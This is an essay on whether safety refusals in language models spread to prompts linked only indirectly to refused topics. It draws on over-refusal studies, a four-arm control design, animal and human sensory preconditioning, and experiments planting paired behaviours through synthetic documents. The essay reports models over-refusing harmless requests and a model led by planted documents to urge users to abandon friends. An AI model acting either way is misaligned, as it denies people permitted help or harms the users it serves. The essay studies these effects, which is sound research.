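# How safety training generalises to prompts linked to trained refusals only indirectly

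## What it means for a prompt to be linked indirectly to a trained refusal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and how to continue almost any passage, including one that asks how to build a weapon. They then give it safety training, the most visible result of which is the refusal, a reply that declines a request.

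Developers can train refusals on only a finite set of requests, and users send requests outside that set. Often the new request is a near copy of a trained one, but sometimes it concerns a topic that no refusal example mentioned. That topic may only be associated with the refused one, or the refusal may cover it only because of some further fact the model has learned. Researchers can test whether refusals extend to such topics, but they first need to define "linked".

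### Fine-tuning, refusal training and generalisation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest form each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. The procedure computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability, and then adjusts the model's parameters to bring the loss down. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write its objective as a weighted sum:

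L = α · Σ l(harmful query, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ l(harmless query, helpful answer)

Here l is the loss on one pair, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two halves. At α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. The second half is meant to keep the model answering all other prompts.

A small number of refusal examples can be enough to make a model refuse harmless prompts too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models (models with no earlier training in following instructions) on 1,024 ordinary instruction pairs and 256 safety pairs. Afterwards, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with only 2 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. But it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it properly answered just 39 per cent of the safe questions in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words.

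Both results are cases of generalisation, which is how a model behaves on inputs outside its training set. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that "outside" is too coarse a word, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork under a new lamp is barely outside the training set, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far outside it. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between its training examples, whereas a six-tined fork lies beyond them in number of tines. So it matters both how far a test case lies from the training examples and in which direction.

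In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They report that training even a quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions. They worry that a model trained on this rule might come to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs, and then do the same in conversations about other things.

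### Four relations between a new prompt and a trained one

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline questions about cinnabar, the poisonous ore of mercury. Cinnabar is then the trained topic, and four later prompts each relate to it in a different way.

The first is a trained question in new words. For example, "where can I dig up cinnabar?" becomes "which places have cinnabar that a visitor could collect?" If the model declines, its refusal has generalised to new phrasing, with no link to a second topic involved. However, wording can itself strongly affect whether a model refuses. Xue and colleagues took harmful training queries and removed the harm while keeping the rest, so that a query about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded these harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original. Before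 safety fine-tuning, their Llama-3 model refused under 4 per cent of them. After fine-tuning with α = 0.2, it refused 71 per cent of the closest versions and 45 per cent of the most distant, which kept little more than the idea of getting documents from an office.

The second prompt asks about orpiment, a poisonous arsenic mineral. Orpiment belongs to the same category as cinnabar, and sharing a category is a borderline case of an indirect link. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how hard this case is to classify in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a model tuned only for helpfulness, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful test prompts. They then fine-tuned it on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed examples that also concerned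 weapons from the harassment set, and examples that also concerned misinformation from the illegal-acts set, so that they could test on those held-out categories. Every narrowly trained model became much safer, both on a general benchmark and in the held-out category. Even the worst gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model.

That result has two possible explanations. Training on harassment may have taught the model to decline harmful requests in general, in which case a request about weapons is another instance of what it learned and the link is not indirect. Or the model may have learned something about harassment, and the effect spread to weapons through what the two have in common. We can't tell from the safety scores alone which explanation is right. Researchers have also measured refusal rates across whole hierarchies of concepts, which at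 least shows how the effect changes with the distance between concepts.

The remaining two prompts are clearly indirect. Suppose the model was trained on many documents in which Tarnholt, an invented mountain town, appears alongside cinnabar mining, and a user asks for a good hotel in Tarnholt. The question is harmless. If the model declines more often because it was trained to refuse questions about cinnabar, the refusal has spread by association. Now suppose the model has also learned that a paint called Harlow red consists of ground cinnabar, and a user asks how to thin Harlow red. The question does not mention cinnabar, but a rule against discussing cinnabar, combined with the belief that the paint is made of it, implies a refusal. "Belief" here means a claim that the model treats as true in its answers across many phrasings, whether or not it is true.

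Association and belief are easy to confuse because the documents that teach one usually teach the other. Negated sentences can help distinguish them: "Harlow red contains no cinnabar" puts the two names together just as "Harlow red contains cinnabar" does, but denies that the paint contains cinnabar. If refusal spreads by co-occurrence, it should extend from cinnabar to the paint after training on either sentence, whereas if it spreads by implication, it should do so only after training on the affirmative one.

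Tarnholt and Harlow red are linked topics, meaning untrained topics that are connected to the trained one. The concept that makes the connection is called the intermediate concept, and in both examples it is cinnabar itself. A longer chain includes a further concept. If Tarnholt were known only for a festival, and the festival for its cinnabar dyes, the festival would link Tarnholt to cinnabar.

### The four-arm test

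If a model trained to decline questions about cinnabar also declines to recommend a hotel in Tarnholt, that alone is weak evidence that a link caused the second refusal, because the model may decline hotel questions about every town. Researchers can test this by giving four copies of the same starting model the link only, the refusal training only, both or neither, and then asking each copy the same questions about the linked topic. In a similar procedure called sensory preconditioning, psychologists pair two neutral stimuli, condition one of them and then test the other.

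Let R be the percentage of questions on the linked topic that a model refuses. The first index shows whether the researcher taught the link, and the second shows whether the model went through refusal training on the trained topic. The rates in the last column are invented.

| Arm | Link taught | Refusal trained | Refusals on the linked topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R00 | no | no | 2% |
| R10 | yes | no | 3% |
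| R01 | no | yes | 11% |
| R11 | yes | yes | 42% |

Indirect transfer is the rise in refusal that needs both ingredients:

(R11 − R10) − (R01 − R00)

With the invented rates, refusal training adds 42 − 3 = 39 points when the model has the link and 11 − 2 = 9 points when it lacks it. The indirect transfer is the difference, 30 points.

The 9 points are mostly what general over-refusal would produce. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble refused ones or are associated with them. Many definitions mention only the resemblance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to benign queries that sound harmful. A question about a hotel in Tarnholt does not sound harmful, so the wider definition is more useful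 here. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, whatever the prompt sounds like.

General over-refusal can be very large. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama-3 model on refusals, with a standard instruction dataset as the harmless half, its refusal rate on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from zero to almost 96 per cent. An association between arithmetic and crime does not explain this increase. R01, the arm with refusal training and no link, measures this kind of spillover, and the subtraction removes it.

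The same arm also controls for similarity of wording. If the hotel question shares a phrase such as "where can I find" with the cinnabar questions, it does so in both R01 and R11. For a fair comparison, the no-link copies should still be given as many documents about Tarnholt as the linked copies, but with the town paired with something innocuous, such as cheese. Otherwise the arms would also differ in how much material about the town the model was given.

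The two arms without refusal training measure how often the model would refuse prompts about the linked topic anyway. Models refuse some topics before any experiment. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B, a finished chat model, refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote only of being proud to be Jewish. R00 measures this starting rate of refusal. R10 also includes the effect of the link documents alone, since a model with earlier safety training may refuse more prompts about a town once it has been given documents about the town's mercury.

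The term "refusal" also needs a definition. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from those where the request exceeds the model's capabilities or leaves out information the model would need. Prompts about an invented town can produce refusals unrelated to safety, since a copy that has never read about Tarnholt may decline because it has nothing to report. Methods of counting refusals also differ. Xue and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Kim and Kim had a second language model grade each reply and did not count partial or overcautious answers as compliance. A cautious hotel recommendation would count as compliance under the first method but might well not under the second.

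The formula has a ceiling. If refusal training alone raises the refusal rate on the linked topic from zero to 96 per cent, the formula can show at most 4 points of indirect transfer, however strong the link. The result is also noisy because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 100 questions per arm, and assuming the answers are independent, the 30 points in the example have a standard error of about 6, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 18 to 42. This interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

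A subtler problem is that the link documents, by placing cinnabar in Tarnholt, may teach the model that Tarnholt is a hazardous place. Refusal training could then extend to the town as one more hazard. One remedy is a further control in which the documents pair Tarnholt with orpiment, which is equally poisonous but absent from the refusal training. If refusals about Tarnholt rise just as much in that version, the rise comes from the general category of hazards rather than the specific link to cinnabar.

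### Why spread matters in both directions

A developer usually wants refusal to spread somewhat beyond the training examples. Askell and colleagues observe that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and a list of refused requests has the same weakness. If refusal followed implied beliefs, a model trained to decline help with a dangerous substance would also decline when a user called the substance by a trade name that was not in the refusal examples, even if the developer had not thought of that name.

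Harmless prompts can be linked to a refused topic too. Most questions about a mining town, for example, have nothing to do with poison. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) measured both the safety gain and the false refusals in a single model, though without teaching it any link. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse requests for manipulative political content, using about 40,000 such requests. Refusals on that topic rose from 9 to 85 per cent. Although the training covered only politics, the average share of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26 per cent to 0.14 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2 per cent. The paper rightly concludes that the safety gain is not separable from the rise in false refusals, since a model that refuses three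 in four safe questions will score well on any test that rewards refusing. In terms of the four-arm test, the study had only R00 and R01.

Extra refusals do not reliably make a model safer. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rate of over-refusal and the rate of compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 41 per cent of benign prompts on the OR-Bench benchmark and still complied harmfully with 12 per cent of the toxic ones. Askell and colleagues similarly write, as a matter of policy, that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

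Developers can reduce refusals of harmless prompts when they know where those refusals occur. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless political prompts to the training data, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one. On held-out pairs, the refusal rate fell from 33 to 4 per cent for the harmless prompts and from 92 to 88 per cent for the harmful ones. But someone has to write the counterparts, and a developer who has not noticed that Tarnholt and cinnabar are associated has no reason to write one about hotels.

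## Sensory preconditioning in animals and people

The logic of the four-arm test comes from an experiment that psychologists have run on animals for about a century. In ordinary conditioning, the experimenter pairs a neutral stimulus, such as a light, with something that matters to the animal, such as an electric shock to the feet, and the animal soon comes to fear the light. Sensory preconditioning adds an earlier phase, in which the experimenter pairs the light with a second neutral stimulus, such as a sound. Once the animal fears the light, the experimenter plays the sound alone. If the animal fears the sound too, its fear has spread to a stimulus that was never paired with a shock.

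*Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) traces the first report of sensory preconditioning to Prokofiev and Zeliony in 1926, and credits the name to Brogden, who studied the effect more thoroughly in 1939. Brogden used neutral stimuli such as a bell and a light, and made one of them the signal for an avoidance response. Researchers have since found this effect, or the closely related second-order conditioning, in species including fruit flies, goldfish, pigeons, rabbits, monkeys and humans.

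### The three phases and their controls

Wong, Westbrook and Holmes describe a modern version in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories* (2019). On the first day, their rats heard a sound and then saw a light, eight times. On the second day, the light came on four times, each time with a shock. On the third day, the researchers played the sound alone and then showed the light alone, eight times each, and recorded how much of the time the rats froze, a sign of fear. The sound and the light swapped roles for half the rats, so that nothing peculiar to either could explain the result.

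Rats may freeze at the sound for reasons other than its pairing with the light. A rat that has learned to fear a light may fear any sudden signal, and a rat that has recently received shocks may be nervous. Wong and colleagues therefore compared 13 fully trained rats with two control groups of 16. One control group received the sound and the light separately in the first phase, and then had the usual light–shock pairings. These rats learned to fear the light but had no reason to connect it with the sound. At the light's last pairing with shock, they froze 69 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent in the fully trained group. The other control group had the usual sound–light pairings, and then received the light and the shock at separate times.

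The fully trained rats froze more at the sound than the average of the two control groups, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 7 to 18 percentage points. The control groups did not differ detectably from each other. So the fear of the sound needed both pairings. The control groups match the two arms of the four-arm test that have one ingredient each, but no group matched the arm with neither.

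The transferred fear was also weaker than the original. Wong and colleagues note that in this procedure rats never freeze as much at the sound as at the light.

### When does the sound become frightening?

The sound frightens the rat by the third day, but the experiment so far doesn't show when it began to do so. On one account, called mediated learning, this happened during the second phase. The light reminded the rat of the sound, so the rat was recalling the sound when the shock arrived and associated the two. By the end of that phase, the rat would have associated both the light and the absent sound with the shock.

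This requires an animal to learn about something that isn't there, which older theories of conditioning did not allow for. Gostolupce and colleagues describe how Holland changed a model of Wagner's to allow it. In Wagner's model, a stimulus can be in the focus of attention because it is present, in working memory because something has recalled it, or inactive. Two stimuli become positively associated only when both are in focus. Holland proposed that the association can also form when one is recalled and the other is present. He based this on experiments in which a signal reminded rats of an absent food while they were ill from lithium chloride, and the rats came to avoid that food.

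In the other account, chaining at test, the rat learns that the sound goes with the light and, separately, that the light goes with shock. It links the two facts only when the experimenter plays the sound on the third day, which makes it recall the light and then the shock.

Another possibility is that when two stimuli start and stop together, the animal may store them as one, because it has never met either without the other and has no reason to perceive them as two things. *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats' gustatory sensory preconditioning* attributes this explanation to Rescorla. Whatever later happens to one part would then affect the whole. This explanation is less plausible where one stimulus follows the other, as in the experiments of Wong and colleagues.

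### Extinguishing the light before the test

One way to distinguish mediated learning from chaining is to remove the fear of the light before testing the sound. In this procedure, called extinction, the experimenter repeatedly presents the light without shock until the rat stops reacting to it. If chaining is correct, the rat fears the sound at the test only because it links the sound to the light and the light to shock, so extinction should remove the fear of the sound as well. If mediated learning is correct, the sound gained its own association with shock in the second phase, and the rat should still fear it.

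Rizley and Rescorla ran this test with footshock in 1972 and, as Gostolupce and colleagues report, found that extinguishing the light reduced the fear of the sound. Holland and Rescorla later obtained the same result with food rewards, and Archer and Sjödén with taste aversions. These results seem to favour chaining.

However, the test is less decisive than it looks. If a light can bring back the memory of a sound while a shock is present, it can presumably also do so during extinction, when the shock is absent. The rat might then unlearn its fear of the recalled sound the same way it learned it. If so, mediated learning also predicts a loss of fear, and the test could have distinguished the accounts only if fear of the sound had survived.

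Another common manipulation, making the food less valuable after training, has the same weakness. Holland and Rescorla found that rats then responded less to the indirectly linked stimulus, and Gostolupce and colleagues take this as evidence that the stimulus has a link to the food. But a chain from the sound through the light also ends in the food, so chaining predicts the drop equally well.

Experiments with flavours are harder to explain by chaining. *Mediated configural learning in rats* describes a procedure in which rats drink two mixtures, one of flavours A and X and the other of B and Y, and then become ill after drinking X. Afterwards they avoid A more than B, which either account can explain. But in several experiments the rats then drank less of A mixed with X than of B mixed with X. Chaining has difficulty explaining this because it links A to illness only through X, which is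 in both drinks. The difference suggests that when the rats fell ill after drinking X, they recalled the original mixture of A and X and associated that mixture with the illness.

### Silencing the brain region that holds the first memory

Wong and colleagues investigated the question of timing by switching off a brain region in rats. The region, the perirhinal cortex in the temporal lobe, stores the memory that the sound goes with the light. It isn't needed for learning that the light goes with shock, which depends on the basolateral amygdala. The researchers could therefore switch off the perirhinal cortex during the second phase, and the rats would still learn to fear the light.

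Chaining predicts that this will make no difference, because the rat has already stored the sound–light memory, forms the light–shock memory normally, and still has both at the test. Mediated learning predicts that the fear of the sound will disappear, because the light cannot bring back the memory of the sound while the region that stores the connection is silent.

The researchers infused bupivacaine, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into the perirhinal cortex of six rats just before the light–shock pairings and of eight rats just after them. Eight control rats received an inactive fluid. The treated rats and the controls did not differ significantly in their fear of the light. But the controls froze more at the sound than the treated rats did, by 15 to 28 percentage points (95 per cent interval), and the treated rats froze no more at the sound than they did with no stimulus. In a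 further experiment with six rats in each group, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins, given after the second phase, also reduced the fear of the sound. This estimate was less precise, with an interval from 1 to 23 points.

This is stronger evidence for mediated learning than the extinction experiments are for chaining, because the manipulation left both memories needed for a chain in place. Silencing the perirhinal cortex just before the test also reduced fear of the sound. A region can therefore be needed at the test even when the learning happened earlier, so showing that it is needed then does not by itself support chaining.

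### Few pairings and many pairings

On their own, the 2019 experiments would favour mediated learning. In *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe* (2025), Wong varied only the number of times the rats heard the sound with the light. Some rats had the usual 8 pairings and others had 32. Both groups became afraid of the sound, and the effect was larger with 32 pairings.

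Before the light–shock phase, the rats received a drug that blocks a type of receptor the perirhinal cortex needs for learning about paired sounds and lights. After 8 pairings, the drug reduced the later fear of the sound, as mediated learning requires, but after 32 it had no detectable effect. The lack of effect after 32 pairings also counts against a simpler explanation of the earlier results, that the drugs damage the stored sound–light memory, although a memory built from 32 pairings may be harder to damage.

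Wong then disconnected the perirhinal cortex from the amygdala. Each rat had a permanent lesion of the perirhinal cortex on one side of the brain, and a drug temporarily silenced the amygdala on either the opposite side or the same side. Silencing the opposite side left neither half of the brain with both regions working, while silencing the same side left one half intact. The two versions do similar damage, but only the first disconnects the regions. The table shows how disconnecting them affected fear of the sound. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the disconnection had no effect.

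| Sound–light pairings | Disconnected during light–shock conditioning | Disconnected during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | less fear (p = 0.002) | no detectable effect (p = 0.67) |
| 32 | no detectable effect (p = 0.77) | less fear (p = 0.011) |

The pattern fits mediated learning after few pairings and chaining at test after many. Each cell has 20 to 24 rats, and Wong analysed the cells separately, so the claim that the number of pairings changes the mechanism depends on comparing significant results with non-significant ones. One such comparison would be weak evidence, but the claim is stronger because the effect of disconnection appears in opposite corners of the table, which a general loss of sensitivity in one group would not produce.

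One result in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe* is still hard to explain. In the published reviews, a reviewer asked why disconnecting the regions before the test had no effect after 8 pairings, when silencing the perirhinal cortex on both sides had reduced fear in the 2019 study. The team suggests that signals from the perirhinal cortex reach the rest of the brain during the test without passing through the amygdala, but nobody has yet shown this.

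Wong proposes that more pairings change the mechanism because the rats gradually learn the order of events. On this account, after 8 pairings a rat knows only that the sound and the light go together, so either one reminds it of the other. After 32, it knows that the sound comes first, the light comes next, and nothing follows the light. The light therefore no longer reminds the rat of the sound during conditioning, which prevents mediated learning. The sound reminds it of the light more strongly than before, which helps chaining. If the proposal is right, mediated learning should survive long training when the light comes first and the sound second, because the rat would learn that the sound follows the light. Wong leaves that experiment to future work.

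The number of pairings is probably not the only factor. Gostolupce and colleagues cite reward experiments in which 12 pairings were enough for sensory preconditioning in rats. Wong and colleagues place one of these, by Sadacca and colleagues, among the work that favours chaining, even though 12 is much closer to 8 than to 32. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, another study with sucrose rewards, also interprets its result as chaining or inference at the test, but acknowledges that mediated learning could produce the same behaviour.

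Holmes, Wong and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *Not "either-or" but "which-when"*. According to *How common is a common error term*, they found evidence for both mechanisms and concluded that which one operates may depend on the details of training and testing. The 2025 experiments illustrate that conclusion and leave little reason to look for a single mechanism behind every case of transfer.

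### Second-order conditioning reverses the order

Second-order conditioning uses the same two sets of pairings as sensory preconditioning, but in reverse order. The rat first learns that the light goes with shock, and then hears the sound paired with the light. It comes to fear the sound here too, and a test at the end may give the same result for both procedures.

Animals can nevertheless learn different things from second-order conditioning and sensory preconditioning. When Rizley and Rescorla extinguished rats' fear of the light after second-order conditioning, the rats still feared the sound, whereas the same treatment weakened fear of the sound after sensory preconditioning. Devaluing the outcome also had little effect on the second-order response.

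The order of events may explain this. In the first phase of sensory preconditioning, nothing frightening has happened yet, so the rat can learn only that two harmless things go together. In second-order conditioning, the rat already fears the light when the sound is paired with it. The sound can then become associated directly with fear, after which changes to the light's meaning no longer affect the rat's response to the sound. Gostolupce and colleagues favour this explanation, in which the sound is linked to a motivational state such as fear rather than to the light or the particular shock.

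Fear of the second stimulus does, however, depend on the first when the two appear at the same time or are perceived through the same sense. Rashotte and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at a white light that signalled grain, and then followed a blue light with the white one until the birds pecked at the blue light too. When the researchers extinguished the pecking at the white light, the birds also pecked less at the blue one. So the order of the phases influences what an animal learns but does not fully determine it.

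The order also determines the effect of extra pairings. In second-order conditioning, each extra pairing of sound and light ends without a shock. If the experimenter keeps the light frightening by still pairing it with shock on other trials, the sound can become a safety signal. Gostolupce and colleagues describe an experiment with rats in which 20 simultaneous pairings already favoured this outcome. After 100, the stimulus in the sound's role signalled safety whether it came with the frightening stimulus or just before it. In sensory preconditioning, the extra pairings come before any shock, so they give the animal no information about its absence.

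### People choose by association

Human experiments usually replace the shock with money. In *Preference by Association*, Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) had people learn pairs of images, rewarded one image in some pairs, and then offered choices between images that had never earned a reward. Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions* reports that 28 people did these tasks in a brain scanner. Wimmer and Shohamy report that receiving money activated participants' earlier memories, and that the hippocampus, a region that links memories, allowed value to spread between them. This is the kind of activity one would expect during the reward phase if the learning were mediated.

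*Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation* (Liashenko, Dizaji and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure with 30 volunteers and computer-generated faces. Each participant first saw six pairs of faces while doing an unrelated task. Then the second face from three of the pairs came with money, and the second face from the other three came with a neutral outcome. Finally, the participants chose which of two faces was more likely to win them money. In the critical choices, both options were first faces, and the only relevant difference was that one had appeared with a face that later came with money.

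When participants chose between two of the second faces, they picked the rewarded one 74 per cent of the time, so the conditioning had worked. They also preferred the first face that had been paired with the rewarded one, with a score of 65 per cent after adjusting for how strongly the reward conditioning had worked, where chance is 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, about 53 to 77, excludes chance but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The preference extended to views of the same face from new angles, with a score of 63 per cent, so it did not depend on the exact picture.

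This design controls for general spillover. The first faces were all equally familiar, and each had a partner. If reward had made faces in general more attractive, both options in each choice would have gained equally and the preference would have stayed at 50 per cent. Any shift from 50 per cent therefore measures how far the effect of reward spread through the specific pairings.

Findings differ on whether people need to know about the link. Participants in the face study could not tell better than chance which faces had been paired, and Liashenko and colleagues cite the same finding from Wimmer and Shohamy. But *One Link to Link Them All* (Arunkumar, Rothermund and Giesen, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which awareness mattered. They used pairs of sights and sounds, in a task that resembled learning vocabulary, and the trained response was a voluntary action. A stimulus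 could activate an action that participants had learned to perform in response to its partner, but this depended on whether they were conscious of both links. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. One plausible reason is that a vague liking for a face can guide a guess without any memory of where the liking came from, while producing a particular action requires a more definite memory.

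### Adding intermediate stimuli

In all these experiments, a single stimulus lies between the untrained one and the outcome. Researchers who study longer chains use the term nodal distance for the number of nodes between two members of a chain. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* defines a node as a stimulus that training has related to at least two others. It also reports that people respond more slowly and less accurately to relations they have had to derive than to those they were taught. After training in a linear series, stimuli seem less closely related the more nodes lie between them.

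In *Effects of Nodal Distance on Conditioned Stimulus Valences Across Time*, Amd, Machado and colleagues (2019) tested how far an emotional response spreads along a chain of linked stimuli. Fourteen students saw happy, neutral or sad faces followed by nonsense words. Those words were also followed by other words, and some of these by one more. Before and after training, the students rated how happy or sad each word seemed on a scale of about 100 points.

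The table shows the size of the change in these ratings, calculated as the average change divided by how much the change varied between students. It also shows how many training trials included each word, based on 15 trials for each link.

| Position of the word | Training trials | Change, happy faces | Change, sad faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after a face | 45 | 2.18 | 5.59 |
| One node away, leading to another word | 30 | 1.39 | 1.96 |
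| One node away, at the end of its chain | 15 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Two nodes away | 15 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The effect shrinks at each step. At two nodes the changes in ratings were statistically significant, but Amd and colleagues did not consider them credible, because the data were at most about four times as likely if the ratings had changed as if they had not. Ratings of the words with neutral faces did not change. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers also found clear effects at zero and one node and only marginal ones at two.

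The more distant words also appeared less often, though, so distance is not the whole explanation. Of the two kinds of word at one node, the kind that appeared in more trials changed more. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the number of trials is equal. The two-node words still changed less, but no test found a significant difference between those rows in the ratings collected over the following weeks. With 14 students, the tests were likely to detect an effect of one extra node only if it was large. The training also mixed all the links in random order, so the results combine sensory preconditioning with second-order conditioning.

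Other experiments find little or no weakening. They use equivalence classes, which are groups of arbitrary stimuli that people come to treat as interchangeable. Someone who learns that A goes with B and that B goes with C will usually match A with C without being taught to. In *Words putting pain in motion*, participants learned classes that contained nonsense words and joystick movements. After some of the words were paired with pain, participants feared the movements in the same class and expected them to hurt, although no movement had been paired with pain and the movements looked nothing like the words. *Safe From Harm* compared people who had learned to avoid a shock signal by experience, by instruction or by deriving its meaning from such a class. The groups differed at some points in training, but overall the people who derived the signal's meaning avoided it about as much as the other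 groups did.

The type of response may matter as much as the distance. In *Derived generalization of attentional bias for laboratory-induced threat*, 56 people learned equivalence classes, and one member of a class was paired with an unpleasant outcome. The 54 who passed a test of the classes expected that outcome more after the indirectly linked stimulus, by 0.78 points on the rating scale, but their ratings of how arousing, threatening or unpleasant the stimulus seemed differed by only 0.04 to 0.15 points. People can evidently expect something bad to follow a stimulus without coming to dislike it. These participants had practised each relation until they mastered it, needing 54 trials on average, whereas Amd and colleagues gave a fixed number of trials per link. Poorly learned links might therefore explain some of the weakening that looks like an effect of distance.

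### Where transfer fails

The controls show that fear does not transfer if the animal has not learned that the two stimuli belong together, or has not learned to fear either of them. Weak learning in either phase weakens the transfer. A single pairing of a taste with a place has been enough for sensory preconditioning, but according to Gostolupce and colleagues, only when the outcome was very salient, in this case the illness that lithium chloride causes.

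Sensory preconditioning is also stronger when the stimuli in the first phase overlap in time than when one follows the other. It is stronger, too, when they engage the same sense or appear in similar places, so an experiment that presents two unlike stimuli in sequence is a comparatively hard test. Differences in timing can even make the effect appear to fail in one laboratory and succeed in another.

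More pairings do not always strengthen transfer. Liashenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfer grew with the number of pairings and then declined. In their study, 12 and 48 exposures to each pair gave similar results, although groups of 15 people could have been too small to detect a slight difference. Wong's rats, by contrast, showed more fear after 32 pairings than after 8. The best number probably depends on the task.

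Transfer can also fail when the test takes place somewhere new. Liashenko and colleagues describe experiments with unpleasant tastes in which the earlier association stopped guiding the animals' choices when they chose in a different context from the one where they learned it. The animals may remember a pairing together with its surroundings, so that elsewhere the first stimulus no longer reminds them of the second. In their own work, however, Liashenko and colleagues found that a new view of a face made little difference.

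Finally, an experimenter can try to break the link between the two neutral stimuli after someone has learned it. In *Manipulating Memory Associations Minimizes Avoidance Behavior*, participants received false feedback about the associations they had learned. The results suggest that this interfered with their memory of the first pairing and reduced avoidance. The study proposes that a similar method might help patients whose fear has spread too widely to lose their fear of associated things while still remembering what was actually dangerous.

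## Experiments that pair two behaviours in documents and then train one of them

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, ran the language-model experiment closest to sensory preconditioning. They trained a model on documents about an invented character with two habits, trained it again on examples of only one habit, and then checked whether the other had appeared too. Ducky, one of their characters, explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. After the second round of training, which covered only the duck voice, the model also began advising unhappy users to let their friendships go. The researchers call it a behavioural coupling when fine-tuning a model on one behaviour also brings out another.

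### Two stages of training

The documents correspond to the sound–light pairings. For each character, another AI model wrote 1,000 texts, called synthetic documents, in forms such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and novel excerpts. They averaged fewer than 500 words. Hahm and colleagues mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained the model to predict the next word, as in its original training.

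The second stage used 1,000 questions with answers that showed one of the two behaviours. Acaciawl, for example, is a character with a strong preference for owls and acacia trees. The training questions asked for the model's favourite animal and the answers named the owl, but neither mentioned trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum physics to conquer humanity, and its training answers expressed only an interest in quantum mechanics and quantum computing.

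The researchers ran the experiment on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. For each behaviour, they collected ten answers to each of ten test questions, and an AI judge counted how many of the 100 answers showed the behaviour.

They also tested models that had gone through only one stage or neither, which completes the four-arm test. Let R now be the percentage of answers that show the untrained behaviour. R00, R10 and R01 were zero for every character in both models, while R11 ranged from 23 to 93 per cent, so indirect transfer, (R11 − R10) − (R01 − R00), was between 23 and 93 percentage points. A refusal experiment is unlikely to have baselines of zero, because over-refusal is common.

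Each rate is based on 100 answers to only ten questions, which makes it less precise than 100 independent answers would. Answers to the same question tend to agree, and if they always agreed, 100 answers would provide no more information than ten. The lowest rate, 23 per cent, would then amount to two or three questions out of ten. The highest rates would still be convincing, and all six combinations of model and character show an effect in the same direction. Two other AI models graded the same answers and put the range at 25 to 93 per cent, so the choice of judge matters little. The reported error bars show only how much the answers vary when the same trained model is sampled again, not how much they would vary with new questions or repeated training runs.

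The experiment also lacks a control in which the documents describe both behaviours without pairing them. The model with no link had seen no documents about the characters at all, so we can't be sure that the pairing matters. The documents might have their effect just by describing both behaviours. The rat experiments of Wong and colleagues included a control group that had met both stimuli without the pairing. The equivalent here would be documents about two characters, one who talks like a rubber duck and another who discourages friendships.

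### Training on a similar but unpaired behaviour

Hahm and colleagues checked whether any further fine-tuning would bring out the untrained behaviour. They taught the model trained on documents about Acaciawl to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls. For the other characters, they replaced quantum physics with artificial intelligence or chemistry, and the rubber duck's voice with that of a schoolteacher or Mickey Mouse. The model learned each substitute perfectly, but the untrained behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the paired behaviour.

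The table shows this result and those of the later tests, all on Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are the percentage of answers showing the behaviour that was not trained in the main experiment, except in the rows on the chain and the reverse direction.

| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a similar, unpaired behaviour (two versions) | 0, 9 | 0, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Chain: a third behaviour, two pairings away | 100 | 71 | 64 |
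| Prompt only, no second stage | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| Activation steering, best setting | 60 | 90 | 70 |
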